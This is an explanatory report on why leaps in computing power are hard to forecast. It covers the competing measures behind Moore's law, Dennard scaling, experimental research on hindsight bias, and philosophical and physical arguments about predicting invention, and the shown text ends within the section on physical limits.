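# Why Leaps in Computing Power Are Hard to Forecast: Hindsight Bias and the Record of Hardware Predictions

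## What the claim says and what counts as a leap

Computing hardware has improved more or less exponentially since the early 1960s, and for most of that time people have tried to predict how long the improvement would last. The best-known forecast is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Chipmakers and their customers plan around such forecasts. People repeatedly announce that progress has stalled or that a breakthrough is near. A common reply is that nobody can judge these announcements at the time, and that only hindsight shows which were right. How far that reply holds depends partly on what "progress" means, and two statements from September 2022 show how widely its meaning can vary.

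Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs graphics processors (GPUs), told reporters that Moore's law was dead (TechPowerUp, *Jensen Huang Tells the Media That Moore's Law is Dead*, 22 September 2022). Five days after that report, Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, told a developer conference that it was "alive and well", according to Intel's own live blog (Schultz, *2022 Intel Innovation Live Blog Day 1*, 2022).

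Huang was answering a question about the price of Nvidia's new cards, and he was talking about performance per dollar. According to the fuller version of his answer in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO proclaims 'Moore's law is dead' over RTX 40-series GPU pricing*, the same money no longer bought a chip twice as fast every year and a half, nor did the price of an equally fast chip fall by half. Gelsinger was counting transistors per package. At a chip conference a month earlier, Gelsinger (2022) had presented a slide also saying that the law was alive and well, which plotted 100 billion transistors per package in 2022 and an aspiration to reach a trillion in 2030. A package is the housing that a manufacturer mounts on a circuit board. It can hold several chips, so the count can rise even if no single chip gets denser and no transistor gets cheaper.

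Both men had a commercial interest in their statements, and Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* criticizes executives for picking whichever version of the law suits their business. The criticism is fair, but each statement is still defensible on its own measure.

### The measures

The oldest measure is the component count, the number of transistors (electronic switches), resistors and other parts on one chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, meant the count on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cheapest size was about 50 components. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components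 by 1975. He also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. The four-page article therefore contains claims about both number and cost, and Huang and Gelsinger could both cite it. It also has a passage on building large systems out of smaller, separately packaged parts, which Gelsinger put on one of his slides.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. A doubling time of T years equals a yearly growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, so the 1965 form (T = 1) is growth of 100% a year and the 1975 form (T = 2) is 41%. Over ten years, they give increases of 1,024-fold and 32-fold. Huang's doubling time of a year and a half, which is 59% a year, matches neither. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed the 18-month figure to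 an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reckoned that more transistors and faster transistors together would double computer performance in that time.

Gelsinger's target of a tenfold increase in eight years works out to 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years, which was already slower than the 1975 rate. In 2023 he put the doubling time closer to three years, The Chip Letter reports, but he still would not call Moore's Law dead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*.

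Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, according to HotHardware's *Intel CEO Vows To Keep Moore's Law Going*. The desktop chip that Gelsinger unveiled in September 2022 ran at 5.8 gigahertz, nearly 8,000 times as fast. Over almost the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 15-million-fold, by journalist Samuel Moore's count in *The Node Is Nonsense*, so how much computing appears to have advanced depends heavily on the measure used.

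Energy per operation is the electricity a chip spends on one elementary step. Its history turns on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors can run faster at constant power per unit of area if voltage shrinks with size. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked the rule out for a shrinking factor κ. Divide every dimension and the voltage by κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. Then:

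- the current falls by κ, and so does the time a circuit takes to switch;
- the power per circuit, which is voltage times current, falls by κ²;
- the area per circuit also falls by κ², so the heat from each square millimeter stays the same;
- the energy per switch, which is power times time, falls by κ³.

Their worked example was κ = 5, a shrink from 5 micrometers to 1. It puts 25 times as many transistors in the same area, each five times as fast and using 1/125 of the energy per switch, with no extra cooling. While the rule held, component count, clock speed and energy per operation all improved together, so it hardly mattered which one a forecaster chose. Since the rule stopped holding in the 2000s, the choice has mattered a great deal.

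Price-performance is computing performance per unit of money, ideally adjusted for inflation. It is Huang's measure and the one most buyers care about. Compute is the amount of calculation a machine or project can perform, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic on numbers that may have fractional parts). Total installed compute is the sum across all machines in service. It depends on how many chips people buy as well as how good the chips are. If spending doubled every year while price-performance stayed the same, installed compute would still grow rapidly.

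A process node is a named generation of chip manufacturing, such as "7 nm". Each new generation shrank features by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The name once matched a real length on the chip, but it no longer does. Transistors of the 130 nm generation had gates 70 nm long, and Samuel Moore reports that Intel's 22 nm generation had gates 26 nm long. Comparing node names with the width of an atom is therefore a poor way to judge how much smaller transistors can get.

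Nvidia's price list shows how widely judgments about what counts as a leap can vary. The table compares the cards Huang was defending with their predecessors, using launch prices and specifications from PC Gamer. A core is one of the small arithmetic units on a GPU, and multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed gives a rough ceiling on performance.

| Old card → new card | Price | Cores per dollar | Cores × clock speed, per dollar |
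|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (10GB) → RTX 4080 (12GB) | +29% | −31% | +5% |
| RTX 3080 (10GB) → RTX 4080 (16GB) | +72% | −35% | −4% |
| RTX 3090 Ti → RTX 4090 | −20% | +90% | +158% |

Performance per dollar seems to have stalled in the middle of Nvidia's product range but leapt at the top. Nvidia also claimed that the 4090 ran one flight simulator at two to four times the speed of the RTX 3090 of 2020, and Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO* notes that the newer card cost 7% more. That is 1.9 to 3.7 times the performance per dollar in two years, whereas doubling every year and a half would require 2.5 times over the same period. Nvidia's own advertising therefore leaves it unclear whether its chief executive was right, and these figures cover a single game and are not corrected for inflation.

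In this report, a trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a technology improves, as opposed to a good or bad year. A compute leap is a lasting rise in available or affordable compute above what the earlier trend implied, or a new technique that restores a failing trend. Both are hard to judge early because the definitions depend on a change lasting.

### Four claims inside one

The claim about hardware is interesting only if it means that declarations of a stall or a leap carry little information when people make them. People judge all forecasts in hindsight, even useful ones such as weather forecasts, so that alone would not set hardware apart. Four separate propositions could support the claim, and each could be false even if the others are true.

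*Nobody can tell a trend break from noise at the time.* Whether this is true depends on how large the break is compared with the ordinary variation from year to year. Suppose the natural logarithm of performance grows each year by a fixed drift plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Doubling every two years is a drift of 0.347 and doubling every three years is a drift of 0.231, a gap of 0.116. The average of n years of growth has a standard error of σ/√n, so the gap exceeds two standard errors once n is larger than (2σ/0.116)². That takes about three years if σ is 0.1 and twelve if σ is 0.2. These values of σ are only illustrations, and the real one has to be estimated from data. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old drift exactly and that the noise is independent from year to year, and both assumptions make a break seem easier to detect than it is. The proposition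 is therefore roughly false for a series with little noise, but true for a decade or more for a noisy one.

When the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* for IEEE Spectrum in 2015, he knew what would end the fall in transistor costs but could not tell whether it was already ending. Over the previous decade, the cost of a given area of finished silicon had risen about 10% a year while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25% a year, so a transistor still got about 17% cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). The decline would end if area costs rose faster than transistors shrank. Mack wrote that in a few years people might look back on 2015 as the turning point.

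*People settle only later which measure matters.* Mack recounts that the industry named its generations after the capacity of memory chips until the early 1990s, and then after the size of features on the chip. Gordon Moore said in 1995 that his law had come to mean almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. SemiAnalysis' *A Century of Moore's Law* attributes the dispute over whether the law is dead to differing definitions. A purist may say it ended around 2005, when Dennard scaling slowed, but under a looser definition vertical stacking and new packaging keep it going. One way to test the claim is to have forecasters write down their measure in advance and see whether anyone still cares about it when the forecast date arrives.

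*Nobody knows the source of the next leap before someone invents it.* Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the speed of a single GPU at inference (running an AI model that has already learned) had risen more than 1,000-fold in ten years, and that better manufacturing accounted for only 2.5-fold of it. The Chip Letter, which reproduces his breakdown, adds that changes in how the chips represent numbers gave over six times as much as manufacturing did. A forecaster in 2013 who predicted the manufacturing gains perfectly, but nothing else, would have been too low by a factor of 400. The other gains may still have been foreseeable, since some techniques are published years before anyone builds them. The strength of the claim therefore depends on what share of leaps came from ideas nobody had yet had.

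*Memory makes past leaps look foreseeable.* This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, and psychologists can test it by experiment. An example from hardware suggests that people forget how implausible a leap once seemed. In 1964 Harry Knowles of the electrical firm Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974. Gordon Moore, who was in the audience, later recalled thinking this ridiculous because his own company was struggling to fit a handful on a wafer. In 1965 Moore published a similar forecast himself.

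People who write down a prediction in advance, along with the measure they will use to judge it, mostly avoid the problems of memory and shifting measures. Record-keeping can't remove the problems of noise and invention.

### What a forecaster may try to predict

"Forecasting hardware" can mean at least three things. The first is predicting that a trend will continue, as Moore did in 1965, which requires past data and a reason to think the causes are still at work. The second is predicting when a trend will break, which requires some account of what drives the trend and when that driver will run out. The third is predicting which technology will cause a leap, which requires choosing among technologies that do not yet work.

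Moore's 1975 paper is a rare example of a forecast that gives both a date and a cause for a break in the trend. The number of components per chip had grown roughly 65,000-fold since 1959, and Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mainly removing unused space from the layout. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, had almost no unused space left, so Moore expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four and predicted that the slope would change within a few years. Mack notes that Intel soon abandoned these memory chips because they made too many errors. The number of components on microprocessors still went on to double about every two years, roughly as Moore had forecast. His slope was about right even though his main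 example failed, so a forecast's slope and its reasoning should be scored separately.

Huang's statement belongs to the second job, with the date set at "now". Gelsinger's belongs to the first.

### Extrapolators, engineers and sceptics

People who extrapolate trends hold that the past rate is the best guide to the future rate, and that one need not know how the industry will sustain it. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) describes Moore starting this way, with a line through five data points. In the method's favor, the trend has continued even as the mechanism behind it has changed repeatedly. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* finds that transistor counts kept doubling for more than half a century. One objection is that every exponential trend ends, and extrapolation can't show when. Another is that chipmakers used the law as a schedule. Craig Barrett, then running Intel, said in 2002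 that everyone at the company bought into it as a basic expectation. A forecast that an industry works to fulfill is partly a plan, so its success may not carry over to trends that nobody is managing.

Engineers who reason from physical limits think they can do better by identifying what will run out. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap of future chip technologies, told Samuel Moore that chipmakers would reach the limit of lithography (printing patterns with light) around 2029 and would then have to stack transistors in layers. His forecast gives both a cause and a year. Dennard and colleagues identified a limit in 1974 but gave no year. They noted that a transistor's behavior near its "off" state does not shrink with the rest, and Mack attributes the rule's later failure to current leaking through transistors that should be off. The weakness of this approach is that a limit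 on one way of improving chips may not apply to others. Mark Bohr of Intel used to joke that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away. The previous generation of lithography machines went well past the limits people had perceived for its wavelength, though Samuel Moore adds that nobody expects a repeat.

Sceptics doubt all long-range hardware forecasts, even the successful ones. Mollick (2006) found it odd that Moore's law was praised as a reliable yardstick, given its actual performance and the fact that Moore himself changed the rate after ten years. Moore also said that nobody could have predicted very far ahead, and called his own success a "lucky extrapolation". Sceptics still have to explain why the luck lasted so long. If it lasted because the industry coordinated around the predicted rate, then some long-range forecasts were reliable, though for a reason that has little to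 do with foresight.

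## Experiments on hindsight bias

The proposition about memory is the easiest to test of the four behind the claim about hardware, because experimenters can control who learns the outcome. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1970s, and Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias in their review, *Hindsight Bias*. Experimenters mainly use two designs.

### Two ways to measure the bias

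The hypothetical design compares people who know an outcome with people who don't:

1. All participants read the same account of a situation, which stops before the end.
2. The experimenter assigns them at random to groups. One group gets no ending. Each of the others gets a different ending, which the experimenter presents as true.
3. Everyone estimates how likely each possible ending was. In a stricter version, people who got an ending must answer as if they didn't know it.
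4. The bias for an ending is the average estimate from people who got that ending, minus the average estimate from people who got none.

In an example with invented numbers, participants read that a chipmaker has promised a new generation of transistors within two years, and they judge whether the transistors arrived on time.

| Group (invented data) | Chance of "on time" | Chance of "late" |
|---|---|---|
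| Got no ending | 40% | 60% |
| Got the ending "on time" | 55% | 45% |
| Got the ending "late" | 28% | 72% |

The bias is 55 − 40 = 15 points for "on time" and 72 − 60 = 12 points for "late", or 13.5 points on average. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the bias by the standard deviation of individual answers and call the result d. If the standard deviation here were 30 points, d would be 0.45.

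In the memory design, the same people write down a forecast and, once the outcome is known, have to recall what they wrote. Suppose a forecaster gave the chipmaker a 30% chance of delivering its transistors on time. If they arrive on time and she recalls having said 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points. If they arrive late, a recalled figure below 30% counts as bias, because her memory has again moved toward the outcome. Of the two designs, this one is closer to everyday talk about hardware, in which commentators report from memory what they expected years ago.

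### The founding experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that started this research, reports using the hypothetical design with about 370 students at two Israeli universities. The students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a campaign that began in 1814 between British troops and Gurkha raiders from Nepal. Each account had four possible endings. In all 24 comparisons, students told that a particular ending had happened rated it as more likely than students who were told no ending. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. For example, students who were told no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding averages were 21% and 38%.

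The four Gurkha-campaign groups' estimates for the endings they were told had happened add up to 171%, although only one of the endings could happen. Telling people that something had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The less likely an ending had seemed, the larger the effect.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Someone who has seen two Gurkha victories in four such campaigns, and then hears of another, should raise their estimate above 50%. So Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The average gap was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, with 94 students, those who had been told an ending tried to guess the answers of others who had not, and the gap was 8.7 points. Learning about mountain warfare can't explain these results, because the instructions asked people to set aside whatever the ending had taught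 them. But in the second experiment, the Gurkha story showed hardly any bias, and nearly all of the effect came from the other three events. Fischhoff attributed this difference to sampling error.

The endings also changed which facts people thought were important. One sentence in the Gurkha account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after bad defeats. On a seven-point scale, readers who were given no ending rated its relevance at 4.3, and readers who were told that the British had won rated it at 5.8. People reading old technical papers probably make the same error. A reader who knows how Dennard scaling ended will see a clear warning in the 1974 paper's remark about transistors near their "off" state, but an engineer reading it at the time had much less reason to single it out.

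*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) used the memory design and became a journal article the next year. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space program. Between two weeks and several months after making these estimates, the students took an unannounced test of how well they remembered them, and then said which events they believed had happened.

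Fischhoff and Beyth's main analysis covered 116 people, and about two-thirds of them showed the bias. For events they believed had happened, three-quarters remembered giving higher chances than they really had. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower chances than they had, which is not clearly different from chance. Delay made the bias more common. For events that students thought had happened, 67% showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months. One weakness is that only 53% of the original forecasters were in class for the second round. Fischhoff and Beyth mailed questionnaires to the rest and included 23 replies in the analysis.

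The size of the distortion is easiest to see from the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers. If x is the original forecast in percent, the typical recalled forecast was

- 54 + 0.37x for events the student believed had happened;
- 7 + 0.63x for events the student believed had not happened.

A student who had given an event a 10% chance would therefore typically recall saying about 58% if the event happened. These lines exaggerate the bias somewhat, because any error in recalling a very low number is likely to be upward. A few of the points behind them also rest on five or fewer answers. Even so, the students had mostly forgotten being surprised.

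### How large the bias is

Across many studies, the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it described as small. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't know it, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

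Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, such as the distance between two cities. Hardware forecasts more closely resemble the real-world events and case histories, for which Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects. An effect of this size can still matter. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it would change the decisions of between zero and about a quarter of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what they learned about the outcome.

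Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people had to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found a d of 0.60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific results. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, puts that effect at 0.40 with 608 participants.

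The atlas also lists two failed replications. In the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) report repeating the same second experiment in Brazil, with a plan preregistered before they collected data. With 431 participants, they found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which excludes zero but isn't centred on 0.12, so one of these figures may be a misprint. The other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Both studies looked for a link with symptoms of depression, and they may not be fully independent.

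The evidence still favors a real effect, because the largest replication succeeded and the meta-analyses cover many tasks. But the failed replications make it hard to assume that everyone who looks back at a chip forecast will be biased by the same amount.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which people misremember their earlier judgment. The next is inevitability ("it had to happen"), a belief about the world. The highest is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own ability to predict. Researchers measure memory distortion by comparing a recalled forecast with the recorded one, and foreseeability by asking people how easily they could have predicted the event. Both methods can measure inevitability. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in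 which the levels varied separately, though they describe the evidence as sparse.

Someone can make any of these mistakes about hardware without making the others. An investor may correctly remember expecting graphics chips to remain a niche product and still believe their rise was inevitable.

The better people can explain an outcome, the more inevitable it seems to them afterward. A surprising outcome strengthens this bias only if people can make sense of it. Histories of computing offer many good explanations, because engineers eventually work out why a technique succeeded or failed. The end of Dennard scaling, for example, has a clear physical cause. Judging from these experiments, people probably overestimate how obvious that end was beforehand, although none of the experiments involved computer hardware.

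The closest evidence comes from business and investment. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen, then mostly thought of things that fit the outcome they had heard. In another, researchers induced hindsight bias in people betting on horse races, who then became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. Investment bankers with more hindsight bias also earn less than their colleagues, though this is a correlation and the bias may not be the cause.

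A survey of 705 founders of failed start-ups, reported secondhand in Nir and Far's popular article *Hindsight Bias*, also suggests hindsight bias. Before the failure, 77.3% expected their company to succeed, but afterward only 58% said they had expected it. People who abandon a hardware company may likewise forget how promising it once seemed, which would make its failure look more predictable than it was.

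Expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found smaller effects among people familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues, using what Roese and Vohs call a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. Learning may even contribute to the bias. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a 2023 study in which people learned facts about some objects, then misremembered their earlier guesses about others of the same kind, though their estimates for new objects also improved. An engineer could therefore get better at forecasting while forgetting how little she used to know.

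### What reduces it

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might help.

Roese and Vohs recommend a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how a different outcome could have happened. In one study, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The technique can backfire, because people who struggle to think of ten alternatives may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

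Applied to hardware, this technique would mean asking how chipmakers might have kept raising clock speeds after 2005, or how a rival to the graphics processor might have won. The exercise takes little effort, but it may not help much. Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective, whereas Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it. Both findings can be true if the average combines this technique with methods that don't work, such as warnings.

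Writing down a forecast does little to help people remember it accurately. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecast before Nixon's trips and had to reconstruct what they would have said. Slightly over 60% of them showed the bias, compared with about two-thirds of the students who had made forecasts.

Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied hindsight bias among scientists in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between preregistering a study and saying afterward that its results were expected. With a sample of that size, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. But the survey tests the bias only indirectly, because presenters chose whether to preregister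 and may really have expected the results they called "expected".

A written forecast is still valuable because anyone can use it to check what the forecaster predicted without relying on her memory, even if she continues to feel that she knew the outcome all along.

### "Seemed foreseeable" and "was foreseeable"

Experiments on hindsight bias measure the gap between what people think before an outcome and what they think, or remember thinking, afterward. They don't measure how good the earlier judgment was. If a forecaster gives a new chip design an 80% chance of success and later remembers saying 95%, her memory is biased, but her forecast may still have been excellent. The experiments therefore don't show that leaps in computing are unforeseeable, even if hindsight bias makes past leaps look more predictable than they were.

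In the Nixon study, Fischhoff and Beyth checked whether events that students had given, say, a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time, judging by what the students believed had happened. The forecasts did fairly well on this test. The main exceptions were events that students had thought very unlikely, and 10% of those they had given no chance at all seemed to have happened. So the students showed hindsight bias when they misremembered their forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves had been reasonable.

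The size of the bias also limits what it can explain. Suppose someone says today that a past leap had been 90% likely, or nine to one. If hindsight had doubled those odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the corrected figure would be about 82%, so the leap would still have been likely. This correction could be far too small for an outcome almost nobody expected. In the Nixon study, the rise from 10% to 58% multiplied the odds by about twelve. Decades of retelling might distort memory more than either experiment did, and no experiment has lasted that long.

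Hindsight bias makes two common kinds of evidence weak: an expert's recollection of having seen a leap coming, and a historian's sense that the signs were clear, especially if the historian starts from leaps that became famous. Sceptics can't rely on impressions either, because even if someone correctly remembers being astonished by a breakthrough, other people may have forecast it.

A single outcome can't show whether a stated probability was right, even if the forecast was written down. Fischhoff pointed out that if someone claims there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, nobody can prove them wrong. The same is true of a claim that the rise of graphics processors was 7% or 70% likely in 2005. But if a forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 70% and only 40 come true, the forecasts were too confident.

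The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 10% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.81, but if the forecaster remembers it as 58%, the score falls to 0.18, which is better than always saying 50%. Scoring therefore has to use forecasts recorded before the event.

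In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested how foreseeable replication results in psychology are by comparing forecasts for 28 studies with the actual results. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied that 70% of the studies would replicate, but 57% did, so the traders were too optimistic. They probably had some idea of which studies would hold up, since the correlation between market prices and results was 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69.

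The same method works for hardware if forecasters name a measure, a date and a probability, and if someone keeps the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones. Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming the old trend will continue, would show whether the forecasters knew anything beyond the trend.

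## Arguments from the logic of invention and the physics of limits

Experiments on memory do not show whether anyone could have foreseen leaps in computing. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued on logical grounds that nobody can predict certain kinds of inventions. Engineers who reason from physical limits claim nearly the opposite, that the laws of nature already show where progress must stop. Both arguments are partly right, but both tend to fail when people extend them from a particular technique to overall performance.

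### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's argument appears in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends, such as Marxism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own five-step summary, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
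2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a theory.

The first two steps are premises, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper defended it by saying that people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof, and he claimed to have a formal proof elsewhere. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had most of the book's arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He did not claim to have refuted it until later.

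McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, whose prediction failed this way. Malthus expected mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food.

Applied to computing performance instead of history, the argument is that performance depends on inventions, nobody knows the future ones, and therefore nobody can predict performance. This supports the sceptics about hardware forecasts only if predicting performance requires knowing which inventions will deliver it, and that premise is false in general. A life insurer can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones or from what. Moore likewise predicted a component count for 1975 without describing every technique that chipmakers would use to reach it.

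One weakness of this reply is that a hardware forecaster has data on only one industry, while an insurer has data on millions of deaths. The forecast works only if the rate of invention is fairly steady. It may be steady if it depends mostly on budgets and the number of engineers, but whether it has been steady has to be checked against data.

Popper's argument left room for forecasts like Moore's. He said it didn't rule out every social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. "Component counts will keep doubling as long as research spending keeps growing" is a forecast of that kind. A Mises Wire article on Popper's argument mentions a similar defense of Marx, that he described tendencies and did not say they were inevitable. Whether or not that defense works for Marx, most people who extrapolate hardware trends could use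 it too.

McDonough also points out that publishing a theory can make its predictions fail. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism and act to prevent it. Moore's law had the opposite effect, because chipmakers who read it used it as a schedule. So people's responses to a forecast don't always make it less accurate.

### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre's version, in *After Virtue* (1981), covers fewer inventions but is harder to answer. It can be put in four steps:

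1. Some inventions consist mainly in working out a radically new concept.
2. To predict such an invention, a forecaster has to say what it will be.
3. To say what it will be, the forecaster has to work out the concept.
4. So the forecaster has already done the essential part of the inventing, and the invention no longer lies in the future.

In his example, as retold in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, anyone who tried to predict the wheel would have invented it in the attempt.

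MacIntyre was writing about the social sciences. His earlier paper *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) argues that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that social life lacks. *After Virtue* adds three other sources of unpredictability. People can't predict some of their own future decisions, they act strategically toward one another, and trivial accidents can have large effects. All of these apply to a handful of chipmakers competing for the same customers. But MacIntyre accepted that modest predictions are possible.

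The essayist Nassim Taleb restated the wheel argument in terms of probability. Crooked Timber's *Futures Past* (2009) quotes the passage, in which Taleb appeals to the law of iterated expectations: if someone expects to expect something later, they already expect it now. In symbols, if E₀ is an average taken over what a forecaster knows today and E₁ an average over what she will know next year, then

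E₀[E₁[X]] = E₀[X].

Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many times faster chips will be in 2035. She thinks next year's laboratory results will either raise her estimate to 40 or lower it to 10, with equal probability. Her estimate today must be 25. If it were lower, she would expect to revise it upward, and she should do so now. The law of iterated expectations means that she can't know in which direction she will be surprised, but she can still make a forecast and be right on average.

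### How new are the leaps?

MacIntyre's argument applies only to inventions that need a radically new concept, and many advances in hardware don't need one. Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes him to caution against some forecasts by Bill Gates, who expected important advances from speech recognition, tablets that read handwriting, and touch screens. All three concepts existed when Gates spoke, so the argument doesn't apply to his forecasts. Touch screens and speech recognition are now standard on phones.

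Transistor design offers a similar case. In a conventional transistor, the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, lies flat on top of the silicon. In a FinFET, it wraps around a thin upright fin. Markov reports in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that manufacturers had adopted FinFETs for their upcoming generations. He cites a paper that Hisamoto and colleagues published more than ten years earlier, with a title describing the design as scalable to 20 nanometers. A forecaster who read the technical journals could have known about the idea long before it was in products, but would still have had to pick it out from the other ideas there, most of which never reached products.

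Independent inventors also sometimes reach the same idea at nearly the same time. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor came up with the integrated circuit separately, within about half a year of each other. When this happens, the problem and most of what was needed to solve it were probably common knowledge, and an outsider might have predicted that somebody would solve it soon. Some inventions are therefore predictable in general terms, but perhaps only a year or two ahead. Their predictability is easy to overstate, because historians notice simultaneous inventions more than those with only one inventor.

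Understanding a concept isn't enough to predict when it will be realized, either. Markov mentions a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) by 2012. Everyone involved knew what a qubit was, but the forecast was still too optimistic. Markov blames such optimism on people assuming solutions that no one had developed yet and overlooking important limits.

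### Four physical limits

Physical limits seem to avoid these problems, because a law of nature applies even to machines that nobody has invented yet. Four limits come up most often in arguments about chips, and chips are much closer to some of them than to others.

#### The energy of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. At room temperature the minimum is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov compares this with the chips of his day, which had fewer than a billion logic gates and used up to 100 watts. If a billion gates each erased a bit three billion times a second, the Landauer minimum would be about 9 milliwatts, less than a ten-thousandth of 100 watts.

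A machine that never erased information could in principle get below the limit. Markov describes superconducting circuits that have done so at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they apparently don't scale to large sizes.

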